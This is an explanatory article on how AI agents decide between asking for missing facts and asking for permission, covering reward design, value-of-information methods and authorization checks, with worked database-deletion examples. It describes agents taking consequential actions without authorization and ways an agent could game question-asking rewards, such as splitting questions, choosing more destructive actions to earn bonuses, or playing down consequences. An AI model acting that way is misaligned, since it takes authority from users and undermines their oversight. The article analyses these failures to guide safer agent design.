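# Information questions and permission requests in AI agents that ask before acting

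## Two reasons for an agent to stop and ask

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools, which are functions that read a file, query a database, send an email or make a payment. The user states the task in ordinary language. The model selects a tool call, the software around the model (the harness) runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model determines that the task is done. Many calls only read data. Others are consequential actions, meaning they are costly, hard to undo or visible to other people.

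Agents usually have one action directed at a person, the ask-the-user action. Developers tend to build it as an ordinary tool, with a name such as ask_user. The agent calls it and waits for the user's reply. Whether the agent completes its task can depend on this action. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, built 516 tasks in simulated everyday apps, each missing information that only the user could supply. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 41.8% of them, and 78.1% when the experimenters gave it the missing information in advance.

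### Information questions and permission requests

Suppose a developer tells an agent to "clear out the old staging databases". Engineers use staging databases to test software before release. The server holds three: staging-1, which somebody used yesterday; staging-2, which has been idle for 45 days; and staging-3, which has been idle for 120. The agent might stop and ask for two different reasons.

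An agent asked to delete old databases may not know what the developer means by "old". It can then ask an information question, whose answer supplies a fact the agent needs, such as "Does old mean unused for 30 days or for 90?" Or the agent may know exactly which databases the developer means and have working credentials to delete them, but lack authorization for a deletion that nobody can reverse. Authorization is the user's grant of authority for an action, and it may come in the task itself, in a standing rule or in a reply. To get it, the agent can make a permission request, which asks the user to approve a specific action the agent could already carry out, such as "May I permanently delete staging-2 and staging-3?"

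Ordinary instructions often leave open whether the agent has permission, although "clear out" may grant it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the case of a user who asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the trash, from which the user can restore it for 30 days, is a reasonable way to comply, but the same request does not clearly permit deleting it permanently.

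Much research on when agents should ask treats asking only as a way to get information. Pochampally argues that the need for permission is a separate reason to ask, one that "can arise even when every fact is known", and gives the two kinds of asking separate labels, alongside acting and refusing. Chen and colleagues also distinguish them. In their shopping example, an agent that finds several recent shirt purchases has to ask which one to return, whereas an agent that finds a raised price has only one option and needs the user's consent to take it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar distinction in its five-step scale. At one level the user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences. At another, where the agent is more independent, the user is an approver, who approves or rejects consequential actions.

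Agents still often use the same channel for information questions and permission requests. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot that uses its query_user tool both to ask the user to choose among lookalike objects and to ask permission to touch something personal. Anthropic's developer kit for its Claude agents sends tool approvals and clarifying questions through one callback, a function that pauses the agent until the user responds. The application can tell which of the two it has received from the tool's name.

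### Four cases

The fact may be known or missing, and authorization may be present or absent. For the staging databases this gives four situations.

| | Authorization present | Authorization absent |
|---|---|---|
| Fact known | Delete the databases | Make a permission request that names them |
| Fact missing | Find the fact, then delete | Find the fact, then make a permission request |

If the developer wrote "permanently delete every staging database unused for 30 days, no need to check with me", the agent has all it needs, and asking any question would be over-asking, which means stopping when it should have acted. If the developer gives the same 30-day limit but a written company rule requires a person to approve each permanent deletion, the agent should make a permission request. Deleting without one would be under-asking, even if the developer would have agreed at once. If the developer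 instead wrote "delete the old ones for good, no need to check", the agent has permission but doesn't know the cut-off. It should find out the cut-off and then delete the databases without asking for further approval.

When both are missing, the agent should ask for the fact first. Until it knows the cut-off, it has no definite action to put to the developer, and the fact may make the request pointless. In *Authorization Closure Graph*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built this order into software that checks an agent's actions before they run. When an agent proposes to cancel a flight and the reason is missing, the software first asks the customer for the reason. If the airline's rules do not allow a cancellation for that reason, the software blocks the action. Otherwise it shows the customer the exact cancellation and its consequences, and asks for approval separately.

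The table does not cover actions that the user has no authority to approve. In the same system, customers may raise a price limit they set themselves, but they cannot waive a rule of the business. Likewise, if staging-3 were under a legal hold, a developer's approval would not authorize the agent to act.

An agent need not ask the user to find a missing fact. The server's logs show when somebody last used staging-2, so asking the developer wastes their time. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated retail and airline customer service. The missing information lay in the world, such as the state of the system or the rules on what an action requires, in 89.1% of steps, and with the user in 10.9%. The split surely depends on the setting, since a customer-service agent works with a large database of records,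 but it is uneven enough to make "ask when unsure" a poor rule.

In their method for telling the two sources apart, a model proposes several readings of what the user wants and, for each reading, assigns probabilities to the agent's next action. If the readings lead to different actions, the agent should ask the user. If the next action is uncertain even within a single reading, the agent should look something up. For example, suppose "old" has two equally likely readings, 30 days and 90 days, and the agent would certainly delete two databases under the first and one under the second. The total uncertainty about the next action, measured as entropy, is then one bit, and all of it comes from disagreement between the readings, so the agent should ask. If the agent hadn't yet read the usage logs, it would be unsure under either reading and should check them.

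When both quantities are low, the method has the agent act. Li and colleagues classify a confirmation required by written rules as acting rather than clarifying, and neither quantity directly measures whether the agent has authorization. An agent can be certain that deletion is the next step without being authorized to delete anything. A lookup can help only if the developer has already given approval, for example in a standing rule.

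### What a reply changes

An answer to an information question changes what the agent knows, but not what it is authorized to do. For example, the agent learns from the answer "thirty days" that staging-2 counts as an old database. If the agent may now delete it, that is because the developer had already authorized the deletion of old databases. A yes to a permission request gives the agent new authority, which covers the action described in the request.

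Wang and colleagues separate information from permission in their records. Each item has one mark for whether its value is current and another for whether the user has authorized it, and a plain fact never counts as authorized. In their example, a fare is $120 and the limit is $100, so the system has the exact price but may not pay it. Users see the same distinction on screen. The notice "Your answer supplies context only" appears under a request for a missing detail. A confirmation screen shows the tool call with its complete arguments and consequences, such as a charge or a refund, and the user's confirmation permits one execution. If the action or its consequences change, the user has to approve again.

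By that standard, a yes to deleting staging-2 and staging-3 does not cover deleting a staging-4 that goes idle next month, or deleting staging-2 again after a colleague has restored it. This strict reading of "yes" is natural for payments and refunds, but between people who work together a yes often covers more. A user who wants to grant broader permission can do so explicitly. Anthropic's kit, for instance, lets the user approve a call and store a rule so that matching calls run without a prompt.

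Information questions and permission requests also belong at different points in a task. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, withheld part of the instructions from agents and supplied it at fixed points in the task. On one benchmark of tool use, agents that received the missing goal 10% of the way through had a 0.78 chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. The chance was 0.39 for agents that received it 70% of the way through and 0.40 for those that never received it. An agent should therefore ask about the goal early. It has to wait to request permission until it can say what it proposes to do, and an approval given too soon may no longer apply if a price or some other detail changes.

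### Questions that mix the two

Agents sometimes combine the two kinds of question. An agent that asks "Shall I permanently delete staging-2 and staging-3, or did you mean only databases unused for 90 days?" is seeking both approval and a fact. If the developer replies "30 days, go ahead", the agent has both, but if the reply is only "yes", it can't be certain of either.

Pochampally measured how often agents act after a plain yes. Whenever an agent ended a task with a question, which happened 227 times, the experimenter sent the fixed reply "Yes, go ahead with that action." and let the agent continue. The agent then called the tool after 97.5% of the 120 simple permission requests, 75.0% of the questions that mixed permission with a request for information, and 33.3% of the questions about timing. The two lower rates are weak evidence against the agents, since a plain yes does not answer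 such questions. If anything, the 75.0% is more worrying than the 33.3%, because the reply contained no new fact, so an agent that went on to act had either not needed the fact or supplied it itself.

Mixed questions are also hard to score. In a smaller study, Pochampally separately varied whether the agent had permission and whether it had the facts. When both were missing, the automatic scoring labeled 51 responses as permission requests only, although each request named the missing fact. Accuracy in that condition ranges from 29.6% to 100%, depending on how those responses are counted. Training that rewards agents for asking questions has the same problem, because it also requires classifying each question.

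### How training rewards a question

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. The agent chooses actions using a learned policy, which assigns a probability to each possible next move given the conversation so far. In each episode, the agent attempts a task from beginning to end, and a program scores the attempt. Training then adjusts the policy to make the moves from high-scoring attempts more likely.

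The simplest reward covers the whole episode. In the set-up of *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026), a program compares the final state of a database with the correct one and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A common way to learn from such scores is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt counts as good or bad only in comparison with the others:

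A = (R − μ) / σ

Here R is the reward of one attempt, μ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. The result, A, is the attempt's advantage. (In practice a tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero.)

Suppose there are four attempts at the staging task, where the correct result is that staging-2 and staging-3 are deleted and staging-1 remains. In the first, the agent asks what "old" means, gets permission and deletes the right two. In the second, it asks nothing, guesses 30 days and deletes the same two. In the third, it guesses 90 days and deletes only staging-3. In the fourth, it keeps asking until it runs out of turns. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The attempt that asked therefore gets the same advantage as the one that guessed correctly.

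*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) points out that a reward for the final outcome alone also gives the same advantage to useful questions, errors and later repairs within an attempt. If all four attempts had reached the right result, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group, however many of the agents had deleted without permission.

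The proposed remedy is to reward individual steps. *TRACE* (2026), which concerns agents that search for answers, scores each tool call by how much it raises a fixed reference model's estimate of the probability of the correct answer. A multi-turn variant of GRPO gives each turn its own reward and compares it with the rewards at the same turn in the other attempts. A turn's advantage is the sum of these relative scores from that turn onwards, plus the advantage of the whole episode. Step rewards can distinguish a careful agent from a lucky one, but only if someone has decided how much reward a question should earn.

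Training also requires someone to answer the agent's questions, and it takes far too many attempts for people to do this. A user simulator, usually a language model that stays fixed while the agent learns, plays the user instead. Some simulators send scripted messages at set points, while others converse so freely that a failure may be due to the simulator rather than the agent. For their tests, Chen and colleagues used a simulator between these extremes, with a short list of questions and answers. If the agent's question matches an entry, the simulator gives the answer. Otherwise it deflects with a line such as "Please decide it yourself".

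For tasks that call for approval, the list also contains the user's decision on whether to proceed. The simulator therefore handles permission like any other fact that the user knows and the agent does not. This is convenient, but it relies on whoever writes the list to include the decision. If the list for the staging task contained only the meaning of "old", the simulator would deflect a request for permission to delete staging-2 just as it deflects an idle question, and an agent trained on such replies could learn that asking permission wastes a turn.

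The dispute is over whether a single ask-the-user action, with a single reward, should cover both information questions and permission requests. It could if approval is just another fact about the user, worth asking for whenever the answer is likely to improve the result enough to justify the interruption. Those who favor separate rewards reply that an agent can be almost certain the user will say yes, and so learn almost nothing by asking, but still have no right to act without permission. Others would not leave permission to a learned policy at all, and would have the harness hold every consequential action until it finds authorization.

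## The case for one reward: ask when the answer is worth its cost

The replies "thirty days" and "yes, delete them" both take some of the user's attention, and either is worth having only if it saves the agent from a mistake. This is the argument for using a single reward that scores how the task turns out and subtracts a penalty for each interruption. Whatever the question is about, the agent will learn to ask it when the answer is likely to improve the score by more than the penalty.

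The argument rests on the value of information, a concept from 1960s decision theory. It is how much better the agent expects to do with an answer than without it. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the concept to language-model agents. The agent estimates this value for each question it could ask, and acts once no question's value exceeds the cost of asking it.

### The threshold

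Suppose an agent has an action ready and can first ask the user, "Shall I do this?" It assigns probability p to the action being what the user wants. A right action gains 1 and a wrong one loses L. If the user refuses, the agent does nothing and gains 0. Asking subtracts c from the reward, and for now we assume the user always answers correctly.

If the agent acts at once, it can expect

p − (1 − p)L

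If it asks first, the user says yes with probability p and the agent gains 1. Otherwise the user refuses and it gains 0. Either way it pays c, so it can expect

p − c

Both expressions contain p, the expected gain from a right action, so that term drops out of the comparison. Asking is better when

(1 − p)L > c

The left side is the expected loss that the question prevents. (If L is so large that acting has a negative expected value, the real alternative to asking is to do nothing, and asking is better as long as p > c.)

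Suppose the agent has read the usage logs and is 97% sure that the developer wants staging-2 and staging-3 gone. Interrupting the developer reduces the reward by 0.1, a tenth of what the finished job is worth. If a recent backup exists, somebody would spend an afternoon restoring data after a wrong deletion, say L = 2. The expected loss is 0.03 × 2 = 0.06, which is less than 0.1, so the agent deletes. If no backup exists, L might be 10. The expected loss is then 0.3, so the agent asks.

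The agent needed no list of actions that require approval. Deleting without a backup is harder to undo, which raises L enough that the agent asks permission. Equivalently, the agent asks whenever its confidence p is below 1 − c/L, which is 0.95 when the backup exists and 0.99 when it doesn't.

Information questions fit the same calculation. If the agent asks "Which databases do you mean?", a developer who would have refused the planned deletion names the right databases instead, and the agent gains 1 rather than 0. Asking is then worth 1 − c, and the condition for asking becomes (1 − p)(1 + L) > c. An information question prevents the loss, as a permission request does, but also secures the gain. The two kinds of asking differ by one term in one formula, so an agent can compare them directly, which is probably the best argument for a single reward.

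Dong and colleagues tested whether agents that follow the rule respond to the stakes. Their agent played two guessing games, asking yes-or-no questions to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1 or diagnose one of 15 diseases for a reward of 10. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, raising the cost of a question from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the average number of questions from 8.5 to 4.2 in the animal game, but only from 7.6 to 7.0 in the disease game. The rule predicts this larger drop in the game with the smaller reward. With an OpenAI model, the same increase in cost barely changed either average.

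The experiment raised the stakes by increasing the reward for a correct diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis scored 0, the same as no diagnosis. This doesn't matter for an information question, where only the difference in score between a right and a wrong answer counts, but it does for a permission request, because a wrong deletion is worse than no deletion.

### REVOIR: comparing a question with an action

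In the guessing games, the possible answers are known in advance, which is rarely true of real requests. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, an agent that applies the rule to open-ended requests. REVOIR needs no training because it does all its reasoning by prompting a language model as it runs.

REVOIR starts with a belief about the user's intent. The model writes several hypotheses about what the user wants and scores each for how well it fits the conversation. The scores become weights that add up to one. For the staging task, the belief might assign 0.6 to "unused for 30 days" and 0.4 to "unused for 90 days".

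REVOIR then drafts an action and scores it against every hypothesis. The weighted average, less any cost to the user, is the immediate reward of acting. To value a question, it simulates the reply that a user would give under each hypothesis, updates the belief, drafts a new action and scores that one. It asks only if the value of asking is higher than the value of acting, where

value of asking = expected value of acting after the answer − cost of the question and the answer

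value of acting = immediate reward + expected reward after a correction − cost of the correction

The second line depends on whether the action is final. If the conversation ends when the agent acts, the terms for a correction drop out. Otherwise, the user can look at the result and say what is wrong with it, so acting also gives the agent information.

Suppose the agent deletes according to the likelier reading, which is right 60% of the time, and earns 1 for a right deletion and 0 for a wrong one. If the deletion is final, acting earns 0.6 on average. Asking leads to the right deletion but lowers the reward by 0.1, so it earns 0.9, and the agent asks. Now suppose the developer can correct a wrong deletion, which also lowers the reward by 0.1. Acting then earns 1 in 60% of cases and 0.9 in the other 40%, or 0.96 on average. Acting is now better because the agent loses 0.1 every time it asks,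 but only 40% of the time when it acts.

That calculation assumes that a wrong attempt does no harm before the correction arrives. If it causes damage L, acting is worth 0.96 − 0.4L, and asking is again the better choice once L exceeds 0.15. The agent would therefore move a file to the trash without asking but ask before deleting it permanently, without needing any rule about permission.

REVOIR does adapt in this way, at least when it answers questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous queries, using a small Llama model and its largest word allowance. It asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its answer was final. When the user could correct the answer, it asked 2.6 and received 1.3 corrections, with no loss of accuracy. An agent that kept asking until its uncertainty fell below a fixed level asked more questions when corrections were allowed,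 9.9 compared with 3.9.

The larger test used ADAPT, a text simulation of cooking tasks in which each user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of these preferences that the finished meal satisfies. Some methods had access to certain users' profiles beforehand, so the benchmark has separate scores for familiar and new users.

| Method on ADAPT | Familiar users | New users | Questions per task |
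|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Plain prompting | 34.7% | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| ReAct (reasons in writing before each step) | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.3–2.4 |
| STaR-GATE (trained to ask) | 34.1% | 33.5% | 2.0 |
| Reflection-DPO (trained to ask) | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR, with example profiles | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0–2.1 |
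| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR asked two questions per task and roughly matched an agent that asked 22. It did better when its prompt included example profiles. The comparison is fairest for new users, because for familiar users the examples included the test user's own profile.

The results above evidently depend on the quality of the agent's beliefs about preferences as well as on the rule for choosing between asking and acting. They come from a version that tracks the probability of each preference separately. A version that used the same rule but weighed whole sets of preferences scored between 33.0% and 36.4% without examples, about the same as ReAct.

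ADAPT also provides little evidence about the burden of an interruption. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the penalty for a question at 0.0005, on a scale where a perfect meal scores 1. REVOIR presumably stopped after two questions because it estimated no further gain from asking. It asked all its questions before the first step of the plan, so the experiment could not show whether it would pause before a particular consequential action.

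### CLEAT: learning what a question adds

REVOIR estimates the value of a question from an imagined reply. During training, this value can be estimated more directly by letting the agent ask, letting it proceed without asking, and comparing the results. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its training method on this comparison.

Training pauses a task at some point and runs five continuations from there, all with the same conversation so far, hidden user goal and policy. In two of them, the agent proceeds without asking. In two others, it first asks the simulated user a promising question, and in the fifth it asks a different question, chosen with less regard to how promising it looks. The value of a question is the average score after asking it minus the average score after proceeding.

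Suppose the agent has just listed the staging databases. The two continuations that proceed guess the cut-off, one rightly and one wrongly, and score 1 and 0. The two that ask for the cut-off both score 1. The fifth asks who owns the server, runs out of turns and scores 0. The question about the cut-off has an estimated value of 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, and the question about the owner −0.5. (A single run is a noisy basis for the second figure, so training repeats such comparisons at many points.)

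These scores also train the policy. Training compares the score of each attempt that asked with the average score for proceeding, so both attempts that asked for the cut-off get an advantage of +0.5. It compares the two attempts that proceeded with each other, so the lucky guess gets +1 and the unlucky one gets −1, and the average advantage for guessing is zero. Under ordinary GRPO, a lucky guess and a careful question got the same advantage.

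An agent that proceeds may still ask something later on its own, so the measured value is what the extra question adds to what the agent would have done anyway. This value changes during training. An agent gains nothing from answers it ignores, and it no longer needs to ask once it has learned to find the fact in the logs. CLEAT therefore trains a small second network, the controller, to predict the value of each question, and keeps updating it as the policy improves. When Huang and colleagues froze the controller early in training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six settings. In use, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero.

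Huang and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in ten settings from four benchmarks. CLEAT had the highest average in all ten. The table gives five of them, with scores in percent.

| Setting | Untrained model | GRPO | Best alternative | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 26.7 | 42.3 | 50.5 | 63.7 |
| Recognizing incomplete requests | 65.7 | 66.1 | 77.5 | 84.0 |
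| Airline customer service | 23.8 | 24.3 | 33.3 | 35.0 |
| Retail customer service | 20.9 | 27.5 | 30.0 | 32.5 |
| Telecom customer service | 20.0 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 24.9 |

The gain on travel planning is large, and most of it comes from the policy itself, since the agent still scored 59.5% without the controller at test time. The customer-service results matter more for this dispute because there the agent changes records, not just recommendations, but the margins are small. Scores varied by one to three points across only three training runs, so the lead in telecom could easily be chance.

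CLEAT supports the case for one reward in an important respect, because nobody had to specify which questions were good or reward the agent just for asking. (Rewards for information gain, by contrast, depend on how much an answer reveals, even if the agent can do nothing with it.) But Huang and colleagues set no penalty for a question unless the benchmark specified one, so the main pressure against asking was the limit on turns. Like REVOIR on ADAPT, CLEAT shows that agents can find helpful questions, but it is much weaker evidence that they can balance that help against a person's time.

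### Where p and L come from

The threshold is only as reliable as the estimates used in it. An agent that reports 99.5% confidence in deleting a database without a backup will act, since the expected loss of 0.005 × 10 = 0.05 is below the cost of asking. If such agents are right only 95% of the time, the expected loss is 0.5, five times the cost of asking.

Dong and colleagues found their models reasonably well calibrated on animals (stated confidence roughly matched how often the model was right) but less so on diseases. Their agent also did badly when the cost of asking was high. In one series of tests, it beat the best-tuned alternative at the three lowest costs, by up to 1.36 points, but lost at the two highest, by 0.90 and 0.96. At the highest cost, never asking was best and scored 0, while their agent, which calculated the value of each question, scored −0.96 because it kept asking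 questions whose answers were not worth the cost. Huang and colleagues also got uneven results when they adapted the method to Qwen3-4B without training. It raised the travel score from 26.7% to 49.2%, but on a game of identifying a hidden target it scored 39.0%, against 49.1% for the plain model.

High stakes make the problem harder. If L is 1,000, the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 99.99%, and checking whether a model can distinguish 99.99% from 99.9% would take tens of thousands of test cases. REVOIR represents confidence much more coarsely. In its question-answering version, the model scores each hypothesis from 0 to 10, and the scores are then converted to weights. If the scores are whole numbers, the highest weight below 100% is 10/11, or about 91%.

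Someone also has to specify L, and it accounts for irreversibility only if they build that in. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) applies the value of information to tool calls. The agent lists the possible calls, assigns probabilities to the values the user left open, and asks about the detail that would help most. It covered 7% to 39% more of what ambiguous tasks required than the alternatives did, with 1.5 to 2.7 times fewer questions. The paper gives the example of a user who says "cancel my subscription", which may mean a pause or a permanent cancellation. But the reward is 1 if the call matches the user's intent and 0 if it doesn't, minus a penalty for the questions, so cancelling permanently when the user wanted a pause scores the same as pausing when the user wanted to cancel permanently.

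### Confident but unauthorized

A more basic objection would remain even if the agent's estimates were better. In the earlier example, the company's written rule requires a person to approve each permanent deletion. The developer has given the 30-day limit, the logs are clear, and the developer has approved almost every similar request for a year. Suppose the agent correctly puts the chance of another yes at 99.5%. With L = 10 and c = 0.1, it follows the threshold exactly and deletes the databases without asking, even though nobody authorized the deletion.

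Learning makes this worse. As an agent gets to know its user, it should ask fewer information questions because it can predict the answers. But better predictions also lead it to ask for permission less often, until it relies on a long record of past approvals instead of asking at all.

The cause is how the theory values a reply. In an appendix, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that, before costs, hearing an answer never lowers the expected reward of an agent that chooses the best of a fixed set of actions. It raises that reward only when different answers would lead to different actions. The proof covers "questions that change only information" and leave the value of each action unchanged. A permission request falls outside the proof because a yes gives the agent the authority to do exactly what it had already planned. If the agent was sure of the yes, the formula assigns hearing it a value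 of zero.

Measures of good questions can share this assumption. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) turns each task into an optimization problem, so that a solver can calculate how much worse the agent's plan might be if a fact stays hidden. It also adds control facts that don't change the best plan, which a good agent should not ask about. An approval that the agent correctly expects would look like one of these controls, because it wouldn't change the plan either.

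In CLEAT's comparison, suppose the scoring program checks only which databases remain. The agent that deletes staging-2 and staging-3 without asking scores 1, and so does the agent that requests permission, receives it and deletes the same two. The request therefore has a value of zero, or less if questions carry any penalty, and training will discourage it.

### Raising the cost of acting

Defenders of a single reward can reply that L should be higher if unauthorized deletion is serious. At 99.5% confidence, any L above 20 is enough to make the agent request permission.

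A higher L helps only while the agent has some doubt. At 99.99% confidence L has to exceed 1,000, and at full certainty no finite L is enough. A very high L also causes over-asking. Suppose the developer has the authority to waive approval and wrote "no need to check with me". An agent with L = 1,000 and 99.5% confidence expects a loss of 5 and asks anyway. The note may raise p, because it is evidence of what the developer wants, but the company's rule is not evidence of the developer's wishes, so p can easily be the same with the rule and without it. If p, L and c are the same, the threshold gives the same decision in both cases, although the agent should request approval only when the rule applies.

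The better reply puts a cost on unauthorized action itself. Let u be the penalty for acting without authorization, even when the action turns out to be what the user wanted. Acting is then worth p − (1 − p)L − u, and asking is better when

(1 − p)L + u > c

If the agent already has authorization, u is zero and the threshold is the original one. With u = 1, the agent in the company with the approval rule asks even if it is certain of a yes, and the agent told not to check goes ahead, so the same formula now gives the right result in both cases.

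The agent may also be unsure whether it is authorized, as with "clear out". If it assigns probability q to the instruction covering permanent deletion, the condition becomes (1 − p)L + (1 − q)u > c. With q = 0.7 and u = 1, the second term alone is 0.3, which is enough to justify asking.

This reply brings back the second category. The reward now contains two separate uncertainties, p for what the user wants and q for what the user has permitted, and evidence about one may not be evidence about the other. To apply u in training, the scoring program has to determine whether each consequential action was authorized, and whether an earlier yes covered that action or a different one. REVOIR's reward has no such term, though its cost function could include one. CLEAT would include u only if the benchmark's score did.

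The category applies to actions rather than questions, so defenders of a single reward can still give the agent one ask-the-user action and one total score, without rewarding it for making permission requests. This is an advantage because an agent that already has authorization gains nothing by asking for it again. But they have to give up the claim that approval is just another fact about the user's wishes.

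They also have to choose the size of u. If u is finite, the agent will act without authorization when asking costs enough. Suppose the developer is asleep and waiting until morning would cost 2. An agent that is certain of a yes and faces u = 1 will delete the databases. Some people would accept that if a full disk were about to stop the company's website. Anyone who would never accept it has to make u infinite, which prohibits unauthorized action however much asking costs.

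## The case for two rewards: a missing fact is not missing permission

An agent that is penalized for acting without authorization learns that it needs permission, but the penalty alone does not teach it how to ask. A busy developer may quickly say yes to either "OK to go ahead with the cleanup?" or "May I permanently delete staging-2 and staging-3, which have no backup?", but will know what they have agreed to only in the second case.

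People who want separate rewards judge information questions and permission requests by different standards. An information question is good if it obtains a fact that the agent needs and can't get from a tool. A permission request may obtain no new fact, since the agent can often predict the answer. It is good if it comes before the act and names the exact action and its consequence, and if the agent then takes only that action. A question can fully meet one standard and fail the other. For example, "What do you mean by old?" is an excellent information question, but it fails as a permission request because it doesn't name an action to approve.

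### A reward in two parts

A simple version adds separate terms for the two kinds of asking to the score for the finished task:

R = T + aI + bP − cQ − uX

T is 1 if the right databases are gone at the end, and 0 otherwise. I is the number of information questions that met their standard, and P is the number of permission requests that met theirs. Q counts all questions, good or bad. X is 1 if the agent took any consequential action without authorization. Let a and b be 0.3, c be 0.1 and u be 1.

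Suppose the developer wrote "clear out the old staging databases", meaning those unused for 30 days. The company requires approval for permanent deletions. In the first episode, the agent reads the logs and asks whether "old" means unused for 30 days or 90. The developer says 30. The agent then asks to permanently delete staging-2 and staging-3, mentions that no backup exists, gets a yes and deletes those two. It scores 1 + 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.4.

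In the second episode, the agent asks which databases people still use, although it could have found this in the logs. The developer says, "Only staging-1." The agent asks, "OK to go ahead with the cleanup?", gets a yes and permanently deletes the other two. Neither question meets its standard, and the yes does not cover permanent deletion, which the agent never mentioned. The score is 1 − 0.2 − 1 = −0.2.

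A reward that scores the final state and subtracts a penalty for interruptions would give both episodes 0.8. Most of the new gap comes from u, which a single reward can also include. The remaining 0.6 comes from a and b, and it matters most if training applies each term to the turn in which the agent asked. If an agent asks the good question about the cut-off and then makes the vague request, its total is 0.1, and a method that scores whole episodes would treat both questions alike. If each question has its own score, training can encourage the first and discourage the second.

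### How an agent could game it

With these numbers, a good question adds a net reward of 0.2, so the agent has a reason to ask more of them. It could split the question about the cut-off into "Days or months?", "How many?" and "Counting from last login or last write?" Five such questions add as much reward as the job itself. The agent could also ask the developer what the logs contain instead of reading them. The scoring program therefore has to account for what the agent could have found with its tools, not just what it had looked up.

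The reward for permission requests has its own loopholes. The agent could ask about staging-2 and staging-3 separately, or ask for approval after the developer has waived it. More worryingly, it could choose a more destructive method than the job requires. If it is allowed to archive a database without approval, a bonus for good permission requests gives it a reason to propose permanent deletion instead.

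If a request earns a reward only when the action follows, the agent gets nothing for a request that the developer refuses. It may then learn to play down the consequences of the action, or to keep asking until the developer agrees. The agent should therefore get as much reward for respecting a refusal as for getting approval.

Setting a and b equal to c removes most of the incentive to ask questions just for the reward. A good question then leaves the score unchanged, and a bad one lowers it by 0.1. The first episode scores 1.0, the same as for an agent that had the fact and the authorization from the start. P should still count only requests for authorization that the agent lacked, because otherwise needless requests would carry no penalty. The slanted description is harder to prevent, because a request that doesn't mention the missing backup looks fine unless the scoring program has data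 showing that the backup is missing.

### Checking a permission request

A program can check much of the standard for permission requests. Wang and colleagues' Authorization Closure Graph already enforces the strict reading of "yes", in which a confirmation covers only one action, as long as that action doesn't change, and an answer to an information question authorizes nothing.

The graph records what each approval depended on. Some entries are facts from a trusted source, some are things the user has authorized, and some are consequences the software derives from the others. Each entry has a version number that goes up when the entry changes. The software checks these numbers again just before it runs the action.

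In the staging example, the last-use dates would be facts, the 30-day cut-off would come from the developer, and the list of databases to delete would follow from both. If a colleague starts using staging-2 after the developer has approved the list, the list changes and the approval lapses. The cut-off still applies, so the agent asks only about the new list.

Derived consequences can be authorized in three ways. An earlier instruction authorizes some of them outright and others only within a limit that the user set, such as a maximum fare. The rest need separate approval. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a traveler pays for a $348 flight with a $500 nonrefundable certificate. The payment forfeits the remaining $152, and the traveler has to approve that loss as well as the booking.

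Wang and colleagues evaluated the system on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Two instances of GPT-5.6 Sol separately reviewed every change the agents made to protected records, and a person settled their disagreements. A change counted as unsafe if it broke the written rules or lacked adequate authorization.

| Tasks and model | Tasks with an unsafe change: plain agent | With the graph | Tasks completed: plain agent | With the graph |
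|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50), DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8 | 0 | 68.0% | 80.0% |
| Airline (50), GPT-5.6-Terra | 18 | 4 | 54.0% | 66.0% |
| Airline (50), Gemini-3.6-Flash | 23 | 2 | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| Retail (114), DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 1 | 87.7% | 85.1% |
| Retail (114), GPT-5.6-Terra | 15 | 1 | 67.5% | 69.3% |
| Retail (114), Gemini-3.6-Flash | 8 | 0 | 80.7% | 82.5% |

Across all six settings, the number of tasks with an unsafe change fell from 75 to 8. AgentSpec, an earlier check that also requires confirmation of the exact action, left 41 such tasks. Agents with the graph completed more tasks in four settings, the same number in one and slightly fewer in one, so the drop in unsafe changes did not come merely from doing less.

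The evaluation has limits. Each agent attempted each task once, with a simulated user. The people who set up the graph encoded the same written rules that the reviewers applied, so some improvement was to be expected. The count of unsafe changes also combines broken rules with missing authorization.

A narrower test is more relevant to the two-part reward. When Wang and colleagues stopped requiring separate approval of consequences but still required approval of the exact action, the number of airline tasks with an unsafe change rose from 6 to 18 across the three models. In one recorded case, a customer of the plain agent approved a cancellation, mistakenly believing that a full refund was available. The agent cancelled the reservation even though it did not qualify for cancellation.

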